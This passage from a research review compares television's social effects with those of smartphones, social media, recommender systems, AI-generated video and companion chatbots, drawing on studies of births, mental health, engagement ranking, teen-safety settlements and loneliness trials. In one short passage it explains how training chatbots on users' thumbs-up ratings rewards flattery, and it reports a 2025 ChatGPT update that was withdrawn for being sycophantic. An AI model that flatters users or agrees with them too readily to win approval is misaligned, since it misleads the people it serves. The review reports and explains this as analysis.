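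Myers and Hooper calculate that, at this ownership rate, at least one partner had an iPhone in about 27% of couples in covered counties if couples form at random. To produce the estimated drop in 2011, births to those couples must have fallen by 14–37% among women aged 20–24 and by 40–56% among teenagers. Myers and Hooper rightly point out that a phone can also affect people who don't own one, for example if their friends stop holding parties. That would make the effect on each owner smaller, but it hardly explains such a large response in 2008.

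There are other reasons for caution. Births to young women in covered counties had begun to fall relative to the comparison counties in 2006. When Myers and Hooper tested that year as a false launch date for the iPhone, the population-matching method produced an apparent 4% drop at ages 20–24. That method also relies on so few suitable counties that its comparison group has an effective size of only 77 counties. Neither method found a clear effect on births to Black women.

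The same decline in births has several other possible explanations. Myers and Hooper attribute 21–31% of the fall in teenage births from 2007 to 2011 to the iPhone, but the recession and *16 and Pregnant* came in the same years. All of these could have contributed. However, each study may also be counting the effects of whatever else made births fall faster in some places after 2007. Smartphones probably did reduce births among young women, but this evidence is too weak to attribute a third to a half of the national decline to them.

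### When everyone else is on the phone

In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) examined 128 countries and found that teenage births began falling faster in 19 rich ones from about 2008. Apple's American contract can't explain a change in so many countries at once. In England and Wales, where the health service provides contraception to everyone, conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and 8.9% a year afterwards.

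They explain this with a model in which teenagers want to be where their friends are. Let *m* be the share of friends who socialize by phone and *p* the price of a phone. The payoffs are

$$u_{\text{in person}}=\alpha(1-m)+\theta,\qquad u_{\text{phone}}=\beta+\delta m-p$$

where α and δ measure how much a teenager values company in person and by phone, β is what a phone is worth on its own, and θ is her personal taste for meeting face to face. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2. For a teenager with θ = 0, a price of 2 makes the phone the better choice only if more than half of her friends already use it. At a price of 1.1, a fifth of them is enough, and below 0.5 she prefers the phone even if she is the first. A steady fall in price can therefore leave a group's habits nearly unchanged for years and then overturn them suddenly.

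The model shows how a gradual change in technology could produce a sharp break in births. The evidence that this happened in 2007 is weaker. Few teenagers had smartphones then, so the tipping would have had to start with ordinary mobile phones. The tests within the United States instead use the spread of home broadband and 4G networks, and AT&T did not start its 4G rollout until late 2011.

The same method gives an implausible result for suicide. A 10-percentage-point increase in 4G coverage is associated with 2.7 to 4.0 more teenage suicides per 100,000, when the average rate was 13.9. Going from no coverage to full coverage would then add 27 to 40 per 100,000, about two to three times the average rate. The birth estimates use the same instrument, terrain ruggedness, so they deserve some of the same doubt.

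National survey data also fit poorly with the idea that phones mainly kept young people apart. Myers and Hooper report that the time Americans aged 15–19 spent with friends fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024. Yet the share of young women that age who had had sex in the past month was 24% in 2002 and 25% in 2017–19. Over the same period, the share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Among women aged 25–29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%. Phones may have helped teenagers learn about contraception, but these trends can't separate that effect from the effect of better contraceptives.

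### Facebook at college, broadband at home

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival with a long-running survey of student health. Students' mental health worsened once their college had Facebook, and more of them said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) puts the increase at 9% for depression and 12% for generalized anxiety disorder, and names unfavourable comparison with others as the likely cause. Girls in Fiji had compared themselves with actresses on television, and Facebook let students make similar comparisons with people at their own college.

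Early Facebook was very different from today's social media. Until 2006 it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The study of its effects on students therefore provides little evidence about feeds, but it does suggest that a network of acquaintances can harm students even when no software selects what they see.

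Broadband's effects in Italy differed by age, much as television's did. *Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025) found that access raised the prevalence of mental disorders by 0.08 standard deviations among people born between 1985 and 1995, and had no effect on those born between 1974 and 1984. The harm came from exposure before the age of 20. Self-harm and urgent or compulsory hospital admissions also rose, so the increase was not simply due to doctors diagnosing more of the same illness.

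### What people did without Facebook

Researchers can randomly assign people to give up an app, though they can't randomly remove broadband from a town. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online, and used some of the freed time to be with friends and family and some to watch television alone.

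People who left Facebook also felt better, held less polarized political views and knew less about the news. The loss of news knowledge doesn't fit the television pattern, since viewers at the 1952 election knew less about the candidates than people without a signal. Facebook seems to have given its users more news than the activities that replaced it. Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, again found that people who left Facebook knew less general news, though their score on a broader knowledge index did not clearly change. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online.

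Deactivating Facebook or Instagram improved wellbeing only slightly. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated for six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.041 without Instagram. The Facebook gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People over 35 seem to account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one, although this breakdown was exploratory.

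West German adults, by contrast, had been more satisfied when they had a new television channel. But the Facebook experiments measure only what happens when one person leaves and her friends stay. She gets away from the app but also misses the invitations that people now send through it.

### Wanting an app to disappear

Economists often value a free product by how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. This measure can be badly wrong when other people's use of the product makes life worse for anyone who doesn't use it. Suppose a student, Priya, compares three situations.

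| Invented figures | Value to Priya |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including her | $0 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$50 |
| Nobody uses it | +$20 |

Priya would need to be paid $50 to leave the app by herself, so the usual method values the app at $50 to her. But she would also pay $20 for it to disappear for everyone. She would therefore be $70 worse off as the only person without the app than if it didn't exist, and the usual method counts her wish to avoid that loss as enjoyment.

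*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured whether TikTok and Instagram make college students better off, using experiments that gave students real incentives to state how much they valued each platform. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. The 2023 version of the paper reports that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer that it not exist.

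Priya uses the app because it is her best choice while everyone else is on it. She and her friends could all gain by leaving together, but none of them would gain by leaving first. Maria, by contrast, would have preferred television to her choir whatever the other singers did.

Students who have never been at college without Instagram find it hard to value a world without it, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction. They may also overlook benefits that they would notice only once the app was gone, although Allcott and colleagues found that people valued Facebook less after a month without it.

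Television could also leave people out, when their neighbours talked about a programme they hadn't seen. But a family without a set in 1955 could still telephone or visit its friends, whereas a student who leaves the app her friends use to arrange their weekends loses part of her contact with them.

### How well did television predict?

| Prediction | What later media did | Result |
|---|---|---|
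| Turnout falls in the elections that displaced media covered | Fell in West Germany and at first in Italy, then recovered in Italy and rose in Trento | Held early, then failed |
| Clubs lose members | Civic engagement fell in Britain, with no loss in Germany | Mixed |
| Births change mainly through role models | Rose among educated German women and probably fell among young Americans | Failed |
| Children fare worse than adults | Younger Italians suffered and older ones did not, but American adults felt slightly better without Facebook | Mostly held |

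The predictions were most accurate where people used the internet as they had used television, for entertainment at home. They failed where people used it for things television didn't allow, such as working from home or joining a protest party. The harm to people who abstain is also new, at least in its scale, because as more people join a social network, it becomes more valuable to its users and those who stay off it miss out on more.

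Another reason for the mismatch is that television already filled many people's evenings when broadband arrived, so an hour online often replaced an hour of viewing. In such homes, the effect of the internet is the difference between the effects of the two media, which can be close to zero even if each does considerable harm compared with conversation.

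## How do AI systems optimize media for engagement, and what have they achieved?

A television executive picks one programme for millions of viewers, while software on TikTok or Instagram picks each clip for one person and records whether that person watches it. Engagement optimization means choosing or training such a system to raise predicted or measured engagement. Television networks have always tried to raise engagement through their schedules, but with much cruder tools.

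### One programme for everyone, or one each

A commercial network sells advertisers access to its audience, so it looks for the programme that will hold the most viewers. Suppose it has one slot, three programmes and three viewers, and can predict how many minutes of each programme each viewer would watch.

| Invented figures (minutes) | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz show | 30 | 35 | 25 | 90 |
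| Boxing | 50 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| Ballet | 0 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The network shows all three viewers the quiz and gets 90 minutes of viewing. Software that chooses for each viewer shows Ruth the boxing, Sam the quiz and Tess the ballet, and gets 50 + 35 + 45 = 130 minutes. Viewing rises by 44% with the same programmes.

### How software ranks a feed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the recommender system on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos down to a few million candidates. It scores each candidate for that user and sends the 10 or 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The average user scrolls through about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

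Systems of this kind typically calculate a score like this:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here *p* is the predicted response of kind *k* by user *u* to item *i*, such as minutes watched or the chance of a like, and *w* is the weight the company gives that kind of response. The software learns to make the predictions from past behaviour, but the company sets the weights to suit its business.

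| Invented figures | Weight | Cooking clip | Clip mocking the user's football team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a like | 2 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| Score | | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.90 | 0.5 + 0.08 + 0.8 = 1.38 |

The mocking clip ranks first, although the user would watch the cooking clip for longer and is more likely to like it. If the company cut the weight on comments from 10 to 1, the cooking clip would rank first, with a score of 0.81 to the mocking clip's 0.66. The company may have raised the weight on comments to encourage livelier conversations, without meaning to make anyone angry.

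### Software that makes the item

A recommender system can only rank existing media, but a generative model can create new media. A company could optimize the model for engagement in much the same way, by producing many versions of a clip, seeing which ones people watch longest, and training it to make more like them.

A limited form of this was running by 2023. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied an Asian short-video platform that trained a language model on titles that had matched their videos well. It then gave about a million randomly chosen users the option of an AI-written title for each video they uploaded. Their videos got 1.6% more views of meaningful length and 0.9% more watch time than those of users without the option.

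Viewers hardly notice titles on this platform, but the recommender system uses them to work out who might like a video, and about 39% of videos had none. The AI tool helped mainly by supplying the missing titles, which improves matching even if the AI doesn't write better than people do. When people would have written a title anyway, using the AI's version reduced their views, and those who heavily rewrote its suggestion did best. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so AI titles are probably better now.

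### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot writes every item itself and gets a reaction to each one. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly.

The feedback can also come from ordinary users. Training on thumbs-up clicks rewards responses that please people in the moment, and training on return visits rewards responses that bring them back, but neither is the same as rewarding responses that help. For example, a man who asks whether his sister was wrong to miss his wedding may click thumbs-up if the chatbot takes his side. If it persuades him to call her, he may have no reason to come back to the subject.

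In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably contributed.

### How much does a bigger catalogue help?

The table shows how far above average the best item would be for one viewer, assuming that the appeal of different items to that viewer follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the software can identify the best item perfectly.

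| Illustration: items to choose from | Expected appeal of the best one (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

Going from three channels to a thousand items adds 2.4 standard deviations. Going from a thousand items to a million adds 1.6, and from a million to a billion only 1.2.

Real systems predict appeal imperfectly, which lowers all of these figures. If predicted and actual appeal have a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked item out of a million is only about 2.4 standard deviations above average (0.5 × 4.9). A system with a correlation of 0.75 would do as well with a thousand items (0.75 × 3.2), so better prediction can improve the top-ranked item as much as a catalogue a thousand times larger.

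But this is the gain for someone who wants one good film. The supply of content matters much more to people who watch a lot. Users of the Chinese platform watch about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each. With perfect prediction, the best 120 of a thousand items average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 for the best 120 of a million. At 120 videos a day, a user would finish the whole thousand by the ninth day. After a month, the next-best item from the million would still be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

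### When the good stories ran out

Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, found this limit in Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read in English. Editors had chosen the stories by hand, according to an earlier version of the study, *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022). In a randomized trial with 7,750 students, software that picked stories for each child raised engagement by 60% in the one section that used it. Engagement across the whole app rose 14%, which is the better measure because it accounts for time that children moved from other sections.

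Most of the benefit came in each child's first weeks. As children used up the stories that suited them best, the predicted quality of the remaining matches fell sharply. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories, rather than the quality of the algorithm, came to limit engagement.

Netflix has a larger catalogue of about 7,000 titles in the United States. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users and calculated what would happen if the company replaced its recommender system with a simpler one.

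| Replacement for Netflix's current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The second row comes closest to television. It implies that personal recommendations produce about 14% more engagement than one good list for everybody (100 ÷ 88). Recommendations are the source of about 80% of Netflix viewing, but the gain is smaller than that share would suggest because most of those viewers would have found something else to watch. The figures come from a model, although its predictions agreed well with a randomized experiment. The model counts whether someone watches on a given day, so it misses a person who now watches three episodes instead of one. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix.

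Netflix's algorithms still seem to be improving. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025, in which some kept the existing system for 60 days while others received every update. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with any viewing by 0.21%. The 0.21% gain is about a twentieth of the 4% difference between today's system and the one from ten years ago, and it took about a sixtieth of the time. This comparison is rough because the 0.21% comes from an experiment and the 4% from a model.

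The updates moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because few people had watched those titles and the software had little data on them. Better algorithms therefore make more of a catalogue usable, which, along with the titles Netflix keeps adding, delays the point at which good matches run out. People finished more titles after the updates, but the share they rated positively fell slightly, probably because they were watching things they would otherwise have skipped.

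Generated media could remove the limit that Freadom reached, since a model can always make another story. But nobody has watched a newly generated clip, so the software has even less viewing data than it does for Netflix's least popular titles and has to predict a person's response from the clip itself.

Meta seems to be getting better at optimizing for engagement. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that the company's largest models can now identify promising Reels, Instagram's short videos, as soon as people post them. More than half of the content Instagram recommends is less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier. The article also says that Meta's biggest ever update to Reels ranking raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, or one or two extra sessions per 1,000. TechSpot describes the effect of Meta's AI on time spent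 as a sharp increase, but gains as small as this one become large only if Meta keeps adding to them.

### Engagement and anger

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, shown in random order.

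The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger than those in a newest-first set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the newest-first set, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking increased time on the platform.

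Stronger optimization would magnify a mismatch like this. If engagement has a correlation of −0.2 with what people say they want to see, the most engaging of a million items will be about one standard deviation worse than average by their own standards (0.2 × 4.9, because that item will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in engagement). If the correlation is +0.2, it will be about one standard deviation better.

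Ranking by what users say they want solves only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because users no longer saw tweets from the other side or attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covers one platform at one time.

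In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested whether hostility itself holds people's attention. They gave 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid rude or hostile posts from a randomly chosen group, using software to identify anything that at least two in ten people were predicted to find toxic.

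People who were not shown the toxic posts spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw fewer advertisements, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The users' own posts also became less toxic. Users shifted some of the lost time to other platforms such as Reddit.

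People can engage with hostile posts without enjoying them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments, because they wanted to see what the argument was about. Yet for some of these posts, participants asked for more money before they would agree to read similar ones.

A platform might be able to reduce hostility without making its feed less enjoyable. A two-month experiment compared an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Maintaining advertising sales may be harder, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that a less toxic feed sold fewer advertisements.

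### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Engagement optimization can also defeat a company's own attempt to reduce use. In spring 2022, the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For one week, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

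Late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase continued for weeks after the platform removed the bonus.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence that its estimate was too low. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system put more celebrity content in those users' feeds.

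The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the bonus reached only about 16% of users. If the effect came entirely from those users, and they accounted for half of all late-night use, their late-night use must have risen by about 30%, which is a lot for one short clip to cause.

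A system learns that someone has a particular taste only by showing them an item that appeals to it, and each test takes up a place in the feed. Generative models make more tests possible because a company can produce a clip on any subject instead of waiting for someone to upload one.

### AI-made video in late 2026

People can see plenty of AI-made video in ordinary feeds, so the closure of Sora, OpenAI's rival to Meta's Vibes, in April 2026 doesn't show that they avoid it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called generative AI content the third phase of social media, after posts from friends and videos from creators.

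The 59% figure for new TikTok users comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Staff opened a new account and counted 294 of its first 500 videos as "AI slop", the company's term for careless, low-quality content generated automatically to collect views. On a new YouTube account, 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, were slop.

These figures come from one account on each platform, and Kapwing sells video-editing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. TikTok adjusts a feed to what the viewer watches, so an account whose first few clips are AI-made may get more of them, and a second new account might have seen a very different share. Staff counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, whatever its quality, so the figures may include some that viewers would not call junk. They also leave out AI videos that staff did not recognize.

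In Kapwing's larger sample of 10,742 videos from popular hashtags, AI slop made up 57% of the videos for children, and 97 of the 100 that staff checked under the tag *#cartoonkids*. Small children can't easily tell a careless counting lesson from a good one, so makers have little reason to take care. Slop's share was 35% in science and education, but below 2% in fitness, music and fashion, perhaps because viewers there want to see a particular person.

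None of these counts measures how long people watch. Kapwing points out that comments complaining about an AI-made video often get more likes than the video. But complaints could help the video in a ranking like the one in the football example, because they count as comments.

### Legal pressure on addictive design

American courts have started to treat engagement optimization as a possible harm. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after finding that Meta and Google had harmed her by designing their products to be addictive (Claims Journal, 2026).

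A much larger case ended in August. Dozens of states had sued Meta, alleging that features of Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta settled during the trial, and a judge approved the agreement the next day. The company denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18.

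| Feature | New rule for under-18s | Default or option |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | Default; only a parent can lift it |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Default; only a parent can lift it |
| School hours | Most notifications off from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Default |
| Likes | Teenagers don't see the number | Default |
| Personalized ranking | Teenagers can choose a feed without it | Option |
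| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off | Option |

The firm rules limit how long and when teenagers can use the apps, while the ranking stays in place unless a teenager or parent changes it. Meta will also show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The Chinese reminders are a reason to check how such prompts affect total use, although those reminders were unusual because they were themselves videos in the feed.

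Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years, including a separate agreement with Texas, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). About $12.7 billion is certain, and the rest depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making matching payments. If rival platforms join, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

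Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The company benefits from this argument, but the experiment with toxic posts supports it, since some of its participants did move to other platforms. A joint limit across apps would also suit the many students who would rather nobody used TikTok or Instagram but don't want to be the only one to leave.

An independent auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general on Meta's compliance, and most of the obligations last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Individuals and school districts can still sue Meta. The new rules apply only to teenagers, so Meta can keep ranking adults' feeds by predicted engagement. The terms Meta announced don't cover generated video or chatbots.

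## Would AI media take more time than television, and replace other people's company?

Instagram's new two-hour limit helps a teenager only if she does something better with the time she gets back. The same reasoning applies to time that AI media takes. An evening with a chatbot costs a man little if he would have spent it watching repeats, and a lot if he would have spent it with his brother. A version of DellaVigna and La Ferrara's formula puts this in hours:

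$$\Delta Y=\sum_j h_j\,(v_{AI}-v_j)$$

Here *h* is the number of hours AI media takes from activity *j*, and *v* is how much good an hour of AI media or of that activity does. If all the time comes from one activity, the effect is *h* multiplied by the difference in *v*.

### One extra hour, taken from two places

Suppose AI media takes an hour a day from the average American, and an hour of it is worth 3 points. The minutes in the second column come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for 2025, but the values in the third are invented.

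| Activity | Minutes a day now | Value of an hour | Minutes lost, case A | Minutes lost, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 157 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Games and leisure computer use, including social media | 37 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Sleep | 542 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Paid work | 182 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Socializing in person | 35 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Effect of the extra hour | | | +1 | −2 |

In case A, AI media replaces other screens, and the person gains 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 point a day. In case B, it takes time from everything else, and the person loses 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 2 points. With these values, AI media benefits the person overall only if more than two-thirds of the time spent on it comes from other screens.

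Case B also leaves out the friend's loss. If she watches television instead, she swaps a quarter of an hour worth 6 points an hour for one worth 2, which brings the total loss to 3 points. Losing 15 of 35 minutes of socializing would be a large drop. The time Americans spend socializing fell by only 6 minutes between 2015 and 2025, and the share who did any on a given day fell from 38% to 30%.

Functional equivalence is the idea that a new medium replaces older ones that meet the same need, as television replaced radio drama. It suggests that generated clips should mostly replace other video, while chatbots that people use for company are more likely to replace conversations with people.

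AI media also have less screen-free leisure time to fill than television had in 1950. Screens already take 194 of the average American's 310 minutes of daily leisure. To take more time than television does now without reducing other screen use, AI media would have to fill the remaining 116 minutes and take another 41 from sleep, work or chores. People can get around this limit by using AI media while doing something else, such as talking to a voice chatbot while driving or cooking, but a survey of main activities would miss that use.

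### Is screen time rising or changing hands?

So far the average person spends little time with chatbots. eMarketer's forecast of 16 minutes a day on generative AI platforms covers all American adults, but 51% of them don't use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). That implies a little over half an hour a day for those who do. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), from the same survey, puts daily use at 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% at 30 to 49, 19% at 50 to 64 and 7% at 65 and over. The oldest group watches the most television, and so has the most low-value time for a chatbot to replace, but is the least likely to use one daily. Daily use is most common in the age range that includes people aged 35 to 44, who have the least leisure of any group, at 3.9 hours a day, although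 much of their chatbot use may be for work.

In November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely to use chatbots than adults, about two-thirds of whom do. Among children who use chatbots, 35% use one daily, and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 have used one for company or for someone to talk to (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*).

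Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely with the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before an experiment, in which 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort at least once in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about 5% used an app designed for companionship. In an American survey, roughly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion. The higher figure probably reflects a broader definition as well as a younger group.

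Video takes far more time, and in Britain that time is mostly moving from one service to another. People watched 4 hours 30 minutes of television and video a day at home in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Tuning into YouTube* (2025), and 4 hours 23 minutes in 2025, according to informitv's *Decline in broadcaster viewing* (2026). Live television viewing fell by 12 minutes, and other viewing made up less than half of that. People spent 51 minutes a day on video-sharing platforms, the same as the year before and 8 minutes more than in 2022, according to Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026* (2026). YouTube viewing rose by 18% to 41 minutes, so home viewing on the other platforms must have fallen by about the same amount.

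Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that British adults spent four and a half hours a day online in 2025, 10 minutes more than the year before. Some of this time is probably also in the video figure, because watching a programme on a phone can count in both, so adding the two would overstate screen time.

Meta reported that time per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, and that changes to its ranking that quarter had raised time on Reels, its short-video format, by over 4% (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*). Meta didn't say what people gave up for the extra time, but children may be losing some sleep. Those aged 8 to 14 spend almost three hours a day online, and 15% to 24% of their time on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp is between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. (Advanced Television's *Half of UK online time spent on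 Alphabet, Meta services*).

### What television could not do

Television viewers have long felt they knew newsreaders and soap opera characters. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship, a bond in which only one side knows the other exists. A newsreader can't hear the viewer, and her programme ends at a fixed time, whereas a chatbot answers what a person has just said, can draw on what he said last month, and is available at any hour.

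Almost sixty years ago the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. To his surprise, some people told it their secrets for hours. Today's chatbots can follow a long conversation and write something apt about nearly any subject.

AI media could add to human company as well as replace it. Some of the 18 AI companion users interviewed in one study had practised a difficult conversation with the chatbot before having it with, for example, a supervisor (Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*). Time with the chatbot might then improve time with a person, an effect the displacement formula leaves out.

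### Ten minutes a day with a chatbot

People feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people chatted with an AI companion daily for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to about 29 after it, although the drop shrank as the days passed. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the relief lasts or whether another pastime would have helped as much.

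Trials with a comparison group have been less favourable. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 Americans to text with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ between the groups. The chatbot users reported more desire for company after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but not at the end.

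Only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size would probably detect an effect of 0.45 standard deviations but would usually miss one smaller than about 0.3, so a large change in loneliness is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a modest one. Replika was less habit-forming than word games for these participants, who had not sought out a companion. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept chatting.

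In a newer trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. After two weeks, only the students who texted a person were less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam reduced bad moods on the day but didn't reduce loneliness any more than writing in the journal did.

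Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students', so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end. She adds that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which Sam could not do, and that few of the students were very lonely to begin with.

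The students could easily find other company, so the results may not apply to someone who is housebound. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, mentions elderly people as a group who might benefit, but the evidence on them is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review that also covers robots, combined three trials with 190 people in total. Loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations on average, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

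All of these trials involved small amounts of time. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is three and a half hours. People within range of the Wesel transmitter watched that much extra television in just over two weeks, and the increase lasted for years.

### When the charm wears off

The largest experiment tested the effects of making a chatbot friendlier. Kirk and colleagues made an open model, Llama 3.1, warmer or colder by chosen amounts using a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or government policy. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

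In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more appealing. The model wrote every reply afresh, so the cause was not a shortage of good stories, which had limited Freadom. The moderately warm versions did best, and people found the warmest off-putting.

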